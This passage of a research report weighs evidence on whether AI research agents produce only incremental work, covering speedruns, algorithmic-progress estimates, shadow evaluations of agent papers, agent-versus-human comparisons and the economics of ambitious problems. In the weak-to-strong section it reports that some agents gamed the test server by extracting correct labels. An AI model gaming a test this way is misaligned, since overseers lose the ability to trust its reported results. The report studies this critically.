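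A similar problem may affect AgentRxiv. Over a series of 40 papers, Schmidgall and Moor's agents raised the accuracy of a small model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 70.2% to 78.2%. Some of the intermediate techniques improved on the last by less than one percentage point. With 500 problems and accuracy near 70%, the standard error of a single score is about

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

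or two percentage points. Testing every technique on the same problems makes the comparisons somewhat more precise than this suggests, but the smallest steps could still be noise. An eight-point gain is unlikely to be only noise. However, choosing the best of many techniques by their scores on the same 500 problems would tend to exaggerate it.

### Do they work elsewhere?

The best AgentRxiv technique produced a relative gain of 11.4% on MATH-500, but an average improvement of 3.3% on other benchmarks and with other models. An agent that reported only the MATH-500 result would have made the technique look more than three times as useful as it was elsewhere.

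Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested this more broadly in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They put many published changes to the transformer into a single codebase and tried them on a range of language tasks. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. The changes that helped were mostly either developed in that same codebase or relatively minor, such as a different activation function (the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input).

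This result is a reason not to add up the gains reported in published papers, but it doesn't count against small changes in particular. Some of the minor changes that did well in this test, including variants of the activation function, have since become standard. The test may also have put the more elaborate designs at a disadvantage, because Narang and colleagues mostly kept the training settings fixed instead of tuning them for each modification.

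The speedrun has also had a success, the optimizer Muon. The blogger varunneal, who writes about the contest, reports that the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it, and according to NVIDIA, so did the developers of GLM-5. varunneal also quotes Keller Jordan, who is sceptical of published results for new optimizers, as saying "I only trust speedruns." He has a point, since a false result is probably more likely to be caught when rivals can rerun the winning code than when a reviewer only reads the paper.

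Muon is the only idea in the contest that METR called a breakthrough, so it is weak evidence about whether the small changes transfer to other models. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas from METR's two best agents were good enough to merge into the code, but also described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Karpathy, in contrast, reported that all of the roughly 20 changes from autoresearch transferred to a model with twice as many layers, though both models were small and from the same family.

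Even changes that work elsewhere may overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that a set of well-known improvements together made training 7.9 times more efficient, while the product of their separate gains was 21.7. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was a third smaller than that product. If the seven surviving gains from the example at the start overlapped to the same degree, their combined effect would fall from a factor of 1.23 to about 1.15.

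### A few changes that grow with scale

The most serious challenge to this view is that small improvements may account for only a minor part of past progress. Gundlach and colleagues studied how far better algorithms have reduced the computation, measured in FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations), needed to train a language model to a given level. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

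Experiments on small models tested the best-known changes, including new activation functions, optimizers and ways of normalising the signals inside a network. Most gave less than a twofold gain, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. Two other changes became more valuable as computation grew. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer. The other was a better way of dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data, known as the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling.

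A short derivation shows how an improvement can grow with scale. Suppose that, with computation C, the old method's loss above some unavoidable minimum is a · C^(−α), and the new method's is b · C^(−β). Setting the two losses equal shows how much less computation the new method needs to match the old one. The ratio is

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the advantage is the same at every scale. If α is three-quarters of β, every tenfold increase in computation multiplies the advantage by 10^0.25, or about 1.8, and a millionfold increase by about 32.

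Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extrapolating to about 10²² FLOPs, which the trend among notable models gives as the typical budget for 2023, they attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer, 3.7 to the better division of the budget, and 2.6 to everything else they included. These multiply to roughly 3,360, and the two changes that grow with scale supply

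(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 ≈ 88%

of the progress. The transformer alone supplies 72%.

This is almost the reverse of the speedrun, where shallow and moderate changes accounted for about 89%. Both results can be right, because the speedrun fixes the size of the task and began with a transformer. A change that helps only in a training run a million times larger would show no benefit there. The speedrun is good evidence of how people improve a system after choosing its basic design, but it cannot show how much that choice contributed.

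### How firm is the 88%?

An older study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), gives a very different answer. It credits the transformer with about a sevenfold gain, or 20% of algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, leaving 80% for everything else, which would fit the small-steps view well. But the study inferred the gains statistically from existing models instead of testing the changes directly, and its estimate for the transformer may be too low, as the paper notes, if the design also made it easier to use more computation. Gundlach and colleagues argue that some of the apparent improvement over time came from scaling up methods the field already had.

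Their figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the estimates, finds the case for growth with scale fairly persuasive, but objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOPs while the conclusions reached 10²³. In the current version, the two large changes still account for most of the progress even if the gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. This makes the general conclusion more robust than the exact percentage, but it doesn't show that the trend continues at untested scales.

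Epoch AI also points out that the experiments leave out better training data, and a later study suggests this omission matters. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site in September 2026, combined model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and newer model designs by a factor of 3.7.

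This result is consistent with the 88%, because the study could not have detected either of the two large changes. GPT-2, its 2019 starting point, was already a transformer, and the researchers chose the best balance of model size and data for every combination. The study therefore measured only the kind of model improvement that Gundlach and colleagues also found to be modest.

The data result is more encouraging for people who believe in small steps. Better datasets come largely from collecting more web pages, extracting the text properly and filtering out what doesn't help, and researchers can test each of these decisions separately. The article cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that automated researchers could try many such improvements and see what works. The advantage of better datasets may shrink for large models, though, because they can absorb more mediocre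 text and need far more text to train.

According to the article, efficiency is also an incomplete measure of small changes, because many modest-looking ones keep larger training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A change that saves no computation on a small model may still be necessary to train a large one. The small-steps view could be more accurate than the 88% suggests, because some of the transformer's gains at scale may depend on dozens of fixes that appear to have no value in a small test.

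### Where the view fits

The view fits research with a stable design and a score that is quick to measure and hard to game, such as tuning optimizers, writing faster GPU code and filtering training data. An agent that makes 1% improvements in these areas is doing much the same work as human researchers, and the speedrun suggests that such improvements can add up to a large gain. The results still need independent checks on other models, because an agent can produce hundreds of apparent gains in the time it takes a person to verify one.

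The view fits changes to basic design much less well. An agent that keeps only changes that immediately help a small model would have undervalued the transformer, and it would reject any method that starts out worse but overtakes the alternatives at larger scales. Testing each change at several model sizes would let the agent look for gains that grow with scale. But this takes more compute, and the agent would still miss advantages that appear only in the largest training runs.

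The view also explains little about research that has no score to improve. In discussing their shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents can't "hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses". Somebody had to decide that the speed of training a small GPT-2 was worth measuring before anyone could improve it by 1%.

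## Whether the gap remains when question, time and selection are equal

Selection alone can make one of two equally original groups look more original. Suppose agents and people both produce work whose novelty scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. If we compare all the agents' work with only the most novel quarter of the people's work, the agents will average 5 and the people 6.27.

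Conferences don't select on novelty alone, so their effect is smaller. Suppose reviewers accept a share p of papers by an overall score, and this score has a correlation of ρ with novelty. If both scores follow bell curves, the expected gap is

ρ · σ · φ(z) / p

Here σ is the standard deviation of novelty, z is the point that cuts off the top share p of a standard bell curve, and φ(z) is the curve's height at that point. For the top quarter, z is about 0.67 and φ(z) is about 0.318, so φ(z) / p is 1.27. If ρ is 0.3, the gap shrinks to 0.38 points.

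The right value of ρ is uncertain. In the Stanford experiment, reviewers' overall scores for proposals correlated with novelty at 0.73, which would give a gap of 0.93. Huang found almost no correlation between ICLR scores and later disruption, so if originality is measured by disruption, selection by reviewers creates almost no gap.

Reviewers' selection can explain only part of the gap. In the 936-agent trial, 20% of the agents' studies and about 90% of the accepted human papers introduced something new. If only 20% of the submitted human papers had done so, a conference that accepted a quarter of them could have reached at most 80% (20/25), and only if its reviewers accepted every paper that introduced something new. But authors also abandon weak projects before submitting them, and that selection is much harder to measure.

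### The closest comparisons

Four studies come reasonably close to a matched comparison, and this report has already mentioned two of them. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner compared agents' methods for correcting bad behaviour in language models with ideas from 28 researchers.

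Of the other two studies, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave agents a training problem that two team members had already worked on for a week. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with the top entrants in machine learning competitions.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
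|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' model | Claude Opus 4.8; GPT-5.6 Sol in one rerun | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Five older models; Gemini-exp-1206 did best |
| Same question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same starting material | Roughly | Roughly | No | Roughly |
| Same time | No | No | No | No |
| Same compute | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Same selection | No | No | No | No |
| Same judges | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

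The last three studies rely mainly on automatic tests to judge the work, and these measure how well a method works but not how new it is. Only the shadow evaluations had experts read the agents' work and grade its originality, and those experts did not grade the human papers on the same form.

### The shadow evaluations

One of the two unpublished papers, by David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and colleagues, is about whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues, is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its goal is an alarm that goes off when new data make the model less accurate, but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The alarm must also exploit something particular to models of this kind.

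The team wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, and had access to the web, a virtual machine and several AI reviewing tools. The agents originally had five days. At the deadline, both had drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject", so the team gave them a sixth day.

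Africa gave the personality paper 3 out of 4 for originality and 2 out of 6 overall. He was interested in one result, that a model can learn a misaligned model's style without its harmful behaviour. Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 2 out of 4 for originality and 1 out of 6 overall. He thought the alarm the agent ended up recommending was very close to two published methods.

Africa and Nguyen both rejected the papers mainly because of the methods and reasoning. Africa found the experimental choices "bizarre" and thought the five personality traits seemed hand-picked. Nguyen objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

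### Where the agents stopped

Both authors said the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own early approaches. The agents' later work looks less like that of a good researcher. In the personality project, the agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it tried one, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. It later dropped its planned main result, that the traits would carry over to untrained behaviours, because an early test found no effect.

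In the TabPFN project, the agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left but never changed direction again, and wrote a paper arguing that the alarm it had set out to build was impossible. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious targets within about ten hours, and both left well over half of their $3,000 in API credits unspent.

Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded to its criticism mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. According to Africa, the agent replaced each hypothesis it abandoned with a narrower and duller one.

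On this evidence, the agents' first ideas were about as ambitious as the human authors' had been, but the agents settled for something smaller when the first results were poor. This reading is tentative because there were only two projects, and the authors compared the agents' ideas with their own early ones from memory.

But it would help explain why agents in the AutoHRS study recovered so little of the ideas behind ICLR talks. An agent could match the human researchers' first idea and still look unoriginal compared with their final one.

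Dropping an idea is sometimes the right decision. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the internal signals the agent tested don't work. The agent was therefore probably right to give up on them, but it made a mistake when it stopped looking for others.

The set-up may have encouraged this behaviour. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed, so a careful negative result was an easy way to comply. The personality agent also became bolder when it received the extra day, and spent nine hours on three GPUs testing a new method, which failed. Telling the same model more often how much time is left might make it more persistent. But the team had already told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough, and they still settled early.

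Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of creative problem-solving, while some of their co-authors think the agents stuck to an early conclusion. These explanations would call for different remedies, since a more inventive model would not help much if it still did not revisit its first decision.

These results have no human control. The original researchers worked for months and used far more GPU time. A graduate student with six days and the same credits might also have tried the obvious signals, found nothing and written up the failure.

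### The rerun and the grading

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, to check whether the results depended on OpenClaw or on one model. The new agent again ran experiments that were too small, made no novel contribution and reported a negative finding. The team gives no new scores from the paper's authors for this run.

In the rerun, however, GPT-5.6 Sol used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of that time iterating on hypotheses and began to test a candidate at scale only after most of its credits were gone. It also found and used a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or place, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The description "gave up too early" fits Opus 4.8 well but GPT-5.6 Sol rather poorly, while bad judgment about how much to spend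 on each stage fits both.

The grading was not blind, and Africa's notes show the risk of bias. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, he complained that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper". That is not a fault, because the agent was free to take its own route. Nguyen's main objections are easier to check because he named the earlier methods that the agent's alarm resembled.

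The AI reviewers, which saw only the finished papers, raised many of the same problems. This is limited evidence that the rejections were fair, because an AI reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as accurate here. The originality scores are still two people's opinions, and there are no scores for human-written papers to compare them with.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also disclose that some core members of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They say they would like people who disagree with them to help run future evaluations.

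### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues chose ten kinds of bad model behaviour, such as flattering the user or giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. For each, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways of retraining a small model, tested each proposal on a GPU for about half an hour and saw one another's results.

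The 28 human researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI to search for papers and to write up the idea. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues then implemented the 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten behaviours.

The score for each safety test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

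(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall score is the geometric mean of a method's scores on three to five tests. Because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, a method that closes half the gap on two tests but makes no progress on a third scores zero. Methods that significantly damage the model's general abilities also score zero.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. However, the scoring disadvantages anyone with a single attempt. A researcher who could have seen that one test score hadn't changed might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

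Selection favoured the agents too. Their result was the best of roughly 150 methods for each behaviour, while people submitted about four ideas. If both groups' scores were independent draws from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of four about 1.0. The agents' methods weren't independent, since each built on earlier results, but the calculation shows that the agents could get a higher top score without having better ideas on average.

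The novelty scores are more useful for judging incrementality. Three Claude models searched for prior work and rated the ideas from 1 to 100, where 21 to 40 means a close variant of a published technique or an obvious combination of known ones. For flattery, the agents' winning method scored 39 and the human ideas 36. For power-seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. By these judges' ratings, people and agents working on the same problem came up with about equally incremental methods. However, the judges belong to the same model family as the agents, and Bao and colleagues found that language models agree poorly with scientists about novelty.

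The best human idea and the best agent method for reducing deception were similar. The target model would state a fact correctly when asked plainly, then contradict it under pressure. Both proposals trained the model to give its own honest answer whether or not the prompt applied pressure, and both cited an earlier paper on this technique.

The human researcher concentrated the training on prompts where the model had given in. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether the statement they contained was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. Both details are sensible, but neither changes the basic approach, so most experts would probably call both proposals incremental.

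The agents' methods were also similar to one another. For flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and for power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard way of teaching a model to favour one answer over another. There were only 30 human ideas across seven behaviours, too few to show whether people's methods would have varied more.

In two further runs, the researchers let agents test only methods that an AI judge rated surprising enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66, well above those of the human ideas, and their test scores matched or beat those of the original runs. In separate simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on flattery. Similar AI judges filtered and scored the ideas, so some of the rise may only show that the agents learned what such judges rate highly.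 Even so, how closely agents usually stick to the literature seems to depend partly on what the set-up rewards.

Thirty agent runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that chose their own direction. If the human researchers had better directions and only lacked the time to develop them, the runs that started from their ideas would probably have done better.

### Five days against seven

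Wen and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model supplies the labels for training a stronger one. They wanted the strong model to become better than its teacher. If W is the teacher's accuracy, C is the accuracy the strong model reaches with correct labels and S is its accuracy with the method under test, then the score is

(S − W) / (C − W)

For example, if W is 60% and C is 80%, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

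Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, which would cost about $17,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues paid. Excluding the researchers' computing costs, the two efforts therefore cost about the same, but the agents had about seven times as many hours.

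The two researchers also had a narrower job, since they only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' tuned versions as examples. The agents made much more progress than the researchers did in a week of tuning, but the comparison doesn't show what the researchers would have invented if they had tried.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods. The best, which scored 0.93, combines mostly familiar ingredients in a way that may well be new. It looks inside the strong model for a pattern that separates true from false, then favours training examples on which this pattern and the weak teacher agree. Next, it makes small random changes to the model and moves towards those that keep the model's preference between two answers the same when their order is reversed.

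Another method, which scored 0.68, trains first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. This small variation on ordinary training scored almost three times as high as the best human-tuned method. The researchers call most of the ideas intuitive and simple but describe one as "alien". That method chooses training examples by combining four measures, mostly of how well the teacher's labels fit the strong model's internal representation of the data. No outside experts rated any of these ideas for novelty.

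The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, which bears on the complaint about safe problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, argues that running many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas will work. This is nearly the opposite of what happened in the shadow evaluations, where agents rejected their best ideas after a few small tests. The most obvious difference is that the weak-to-strong agents received a score after every attempt. Agents seem to persist when they can see from a score that they are making progress, and to settle for less when they have to judge that themselves.

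People still supplied part of the variety. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. Jack Clark, writing in his newsletter Import AI (2026), considers proposing research directions the only meaningful role people played in the study.

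The 0.97 is probably too high as a measure of general progress. The agents could submit unlimited answers to the test server, which let them adapt to the test, and some found ways to extract the correct labels. The team disqualified the cheating it detected. The best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse. When the team tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

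### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

In 2025, agents were far behind the best people even on problems with a clear score. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on seven conference competitions, with problems such as predicting rainfall and making a model forget some of its training data. They scored results on a scale where the official starting method was 0 and the top human entry was 100. The best agent, which ran on Gemini-exp-1206, averaged 9.3. Most of that came from rainfall prediction, where it scored 43.1. Its average on the other six tasks was 3.7.

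The agents had up to five hours per attempt on most tasks, and their result was the best of eight attempts. The human standard was the best entry in an entire competition, which is a very selective baseline. An agent running on GPT-4o averaged 5.4 on its own and 3.5 when given ideas from top entrants or leading papers, so besides any shortage of ideas, it evidently struggled to turn good ideas into working code.

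By 2026, agents had beaten the human baselines in both Anthropic studies. The gap in performance on measurable problems has almost certainly narrowed, but these results don't form a single trend, because the tasks differ and the later human baselines were much easier to beat than a competition winner. Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun also got further with stronger models, but they didn't invent a fundamentally new method.

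There is less evidence on open-ended questions. In the shadow evaluations, early trials of Opus 4.8 without its reasoning mode produced much worse papers than the final runs, so better models may well improve paper quality. GPT-5.6 Sol chose better data than Opus 4.8 but didn't produce a more original result. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. They may not have full access to Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which they say Anthropic deliberately limited.

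### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would give graduate students and agents the same open questions, budget and blind judges. The questions could come from unpublished papers, as in the shadow evaluations, so that neither group could look up the answers. Both groups would receive the same reading list, starting code and GPU credits.

A study could fairly easily give students and agents equal budgets. The follow-up to the Stanford experiment paid $20 an hour, and at that rate $3,000 buys 150 hours of a student's time, or nearly four working weeks. An agent could have $3,000 of model calls over the same four weeks. A second group of agents could have only 150 hours, to show whether equal money and equal hours give different answers.

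Each student and each agent would submit one paper, and the judges would review every paper, including the failures. Agents could still try many ideas and choose the best, as students do, but all the attempts would count against the same budget. This would remove the selection that distorts most existing comparisons.

An editor would put the papers into a common format, because the agents' dense writing could otherwise reveal which papers are theirs. The judges would search for earlier work before scoring novelty, and would score soundness and importance separately. They would also score the original authors' papers without knowing which ones those are. That would show how much of the gap between an agent's paper and a published one comes from the author being human and how much from the extra months of work.

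The sample would have to be much larger than two. Novelty scores in the Stanford experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.3 on a ten-point scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point at the usual 5% significance level, each side would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.3² / 0.5² ≈ 106

projects. At $3,000 each, the 212 projects would cost about $640,000, before computing and reviewing. A test that only had to detect a full point would need 27 projects on each side and about $160,000.

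Students and agents could also record the hypotheses they were considering on the first day, at the halfway point and at the end. Judges could rate each list separately to find out when any gap arises. If the shadow evaluations are a good guide, the two groups would get similar ratings on the first day, and the agents would fall behind after their first experiments failed. If Tang and Yang are right, the agents' ideas would be closer to the reading list than the students' from the start.

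The hardest choice is whether to let the students use AI. Many researchers now use it, so a ban would make the baseline artificial, but a student who asked a model for ideas would no longer provide a purely human comparison. The fairest solution is probably to have one group of students use AI and another work without it, which would add 106 projects to the larger version of the test.

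## When choosing tractable problems is a mistake

Even if such an experiment showed that agents settle for smaller problems than students do, the preference might still be sensible. Scientists have long defended working on problems they can solve. The defence is good, but people sometimes apply it too broadly.

### The case for tractable problems

The best-known argument for choosing tractable problems comes from the biologist Peter Medawar. Today in Science History traces it to his 1964 review of a book by Arthur Koestler. According to a reader's review on LibraryThing, Koestler had complained that scientists avoid the big, hard questions. Medawar replied that nobody admires a scientist for failing at problems beyond his competence. *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 2008) quotes him as writing that "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can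 solve."

Under this rule, a researcher sets aside the problems that seem impossible and picks the most important one that remains. A researcher who seeks tractable problems puts importance second, and Medawar would not have approved. Chemistry World's *Why working on something that's just 'interesting' is not enough* quotes his advice that anyone who wants to make important discoveries must study important problems.

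In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn explains why a field that sticks to solvable problems can move quickly. He compares ordinary research, which he calls normal science, to solving puzzles. The picture on a jigsaw puzzle may be dull, but the solver knows that the pieces fit. A paradigm, meaning the theories, methods and model solutions that a field takes for granted, gives scientists similar confidence. They can concentrate on problems that only their own lack of ingenuity would stop them from solving. A cure for cancer matters more than a better spectrometer, but the cure may not exist.

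The puzzles Kuhn describes as normal science can be hard. Eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 one of them worked out how to apply the existing laws. Kuhn observes that scientists look down on work that repeats an established procedure, such as computing another table of planetary positions. They may be able to predict a puzzle's answer, but they still have to work out how to reach it. Kuhn's account therefore does little to justify an agent running a familiar test on one more small model.

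Kuhn also recognised that a paradigm can cut a community off from important problems that cannot be stated with its concepts and instruments. Scientists may dismiss these problems as metaphysics, or as too much trouble to be worth the time. He thought a field usually loosens its rules only in a crisis, when competing versions of the paradigm multiply.

### Hamming's reply

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, said in his talk *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986) that a problem is important only if the researcher has a "reasonable attack" on it. Success with time travel, teleportation or antigravity would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because nobody knew how to begin.

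But a reasonable attack can still fail. Hamming complained that average scientists spend almost all their time on "routine safe work", on problems they themselves think are unimportant and unlikely to lead anywhere important. Great scientists, he said, keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind without yet knowing how to attack them. When a new idea bears on one, they drop everything else and pursue it. These attempts often fail, but a few successes are enough for a career.

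Hamming thought small problems were worth working on too. He thought fame had ruined Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, by making small problems seem beneath him. He said people in that position stop planting the acorns from which oak trees grow. He also described how changing a question slightly could make routine work important. When he tired of solving one computing problem after another, he started looking for methods that would handle all of the next year's problems.

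Hamming's evidence comes mostly from people who succeeded. Somebody who had a reasonable attack on an important problem, worked on it for twenty years and failed would probably not appear in his stories. He admits to a similar bias in his claim that great scientists find the struggle worthwhile, saying that he never dared to ask the others.

Medawar and Hamming would both reject antigravity as a research problem, along with any problem whose only merit is that someone can finish it. They leave open whether to work on an important problem when the approach to it will probably fail.

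### Safe and ambitious problems in numbers

Suppose that a safe problem succeeds half the time and is worth 1, while an ambitious one succeeds 2% of the time and is worth 40. The expected values are

safe: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
ambitious: 0.02 × 40 = 0.8

The ambitious problem is the better bet on average, but a researcher who has to publish will still pick the safe one. A student with time for five projects has a 97% chance of at least one success with safe problems (1 − 0.5⁵) and a 10% chance with ambitious ones (1 − 0.98⁵). The student would need 35 ambitious projects for a better than even chance of at least one success, more than most people will attempt in a career.

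A community can spread the risk. If 100 researchers all work on different problems, the results are as follows:

| Choice | Expected total | Chance of at least one large success | Chance of nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | 50 | 0% | almost 0% |
| 50 safe, 50 ambitious | 65 | 64% | almost 0% |
| All ambitious | 80 | 87% | 13% |

The all-ambitious community has the highest expected total, but it has a 40% chance of getting at most one large success, which would leave it with less than the 50 expected from the all-safe community. A funder who could not tolerate that risk might reasonably prefer the even split. The all-safe community has the most predictable total but never produces a large success.

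If all 100 researchers choose the same safe problem, the total is at most 1, because solving a problem again adds nothing. That is far lower than the total in any row of the table, so in this model, crowding onto one problem can reduce the total much more than choosing safe problems does.

In the model, it makes sense for a student to prefer safe problems because the student has only one career. But a company that runs 100 agents cares about their combined results and can accept 98 failures. Its agents have no comparable reason to prefer safe problems unless the company needs every run to produce a paper.

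### How the answer changes

The case for choosing an ambitious problem depends heavily on its chance of success. The two kinds of problem have equal expected values when the ambitious one succeeds 1.25% of the time (0.5 / 40). At 1%, its expected value falls to 0.4, below the safe problem's 0.5. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance in advance, and experience helps only slowly, since a hundred failures in a row would happen 37% of the time if the true chance were 1% and still 13% of the time if it were 2%.

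Cost matters too. If a safe project costs 1 unit, the ambitious one is better value only if it costs less than 1.6 units (0.8 / 0.5). The computing for many ambitious machine learning projects costs far more than that.

Researchers can lower the cost by testing ideas cheaply first. Suppose an ambitious project costs 3 units, so that it returns only 0.27 per unit. A pilot experiment costs a tenth as much and screens out nine-tenths of the projects that would fail, without losing any that would succeed. The average cost then falls to

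0.3 + 2.7 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.62

and the return rises to about 1.29 per unit, well above the 0.5 for a safe project. But if the pilot also rejects three-quarters of the projects that would have succeeded, the return is only 0.35, and the safe project is better again. The risk is real in machine learning, where an idea like the transformer can show much less of its advantage in a small test than at full scale.

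In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), Foster, Al Omari and colleagues tested this kind of screening in agents. At each step, an agent wrote 15 candidate solutions to a machine learning task, and one was chosen to run. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, the average score over 20 tasks was 0.684 when the choice was random, 0.711 when a language model chose, and 0.729 when the model first saw results from pilot experiments lasting up to five minutes. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, so the model with pilot results achieved most of the possible improvement over random choice.

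An agent that could judge which options are likely to work would waste less computing on hopeless ideas. But Foster and colleagues developed their method on past runs in which the search had favoured solutions with strong early scores. Those solutions got more follow-up work and so more chances to reach a high score, a bias the team acknowledges. An approach that starts badly and improves later would look worse in such data than it is.

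Duplication changes the answer most. If several people attack the same safe problem independently, the first adds 0.5 to the expected total, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. The second person would add more by working on an ambitious problem, even if its chance of success were only 1%. Many more people can usefully work on the same ambitious problem, because each will probably fail and leave it open. With the original odds, 24 people could work on it before the next person would add more by starting a new safe problem.

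The model leaves out any benefit that small results bring to large ones. Suppose the work of the 50 safe researchers raised everyone else's odds from 2% to 3%. The even split would then be worth 25 + 50 × 0.03 × 40 = 85, more than the 80 from putting everyone on ambitious problems. Hamming's acorns fit this version well. But it is hard to know which small results will help, since a new benchmark variant may not improve anyone's odds.

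### The division of cognitive labour

Philosophers of science who study the division of cognitive labour ask how a community should spread its members over problems and methods. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) showed that what is rational for each scientist may be bad for the community. If everyone who wants the right answer works on the most promising approach, nobody tries the others.

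Suppose ten researchers want to solve the same problem, and each can use method A, which has a 60% chance of working, or method B, which has a 20% chance. Adding people to a method does not improve its chances. If all ten choose A, the group has a 60% chance of solving the problem. If one of them switches to B, and the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance rises to 68% (1 − 0.4 × 0.8).

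Kitcher argued that selfish motives can help. If the person who solves the problem gets all the credit, each of the ten researchers on method A has about a 6% chance of winning it, while the first to switch to B would have a chance of nearly 20%. Ambitious researchers will therefore switch until the odds are roughly equal, with seven or eight on A and two or three on B, even though none of them thinks B is the better method.

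Copies of a language model do not automatically have this rivalry. Given the same information, they tend to judge the same method best, and the tenth copy has no incentive to choose B unless someone adds a reward for being different. Even a visible ranking can backfire, as it did when agents in the 936-agent trial crowded around an early leader.

Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon simulated the problem in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). Each point on a grid is an approach to a topic, and its height is the significance of what a scientist would learn from it. The simulated scientists begin in the low areas and look for two hills. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, while "mavericks" avoid them. The mavericks did much better, and adding some to a population of followers made the whole community more productive.

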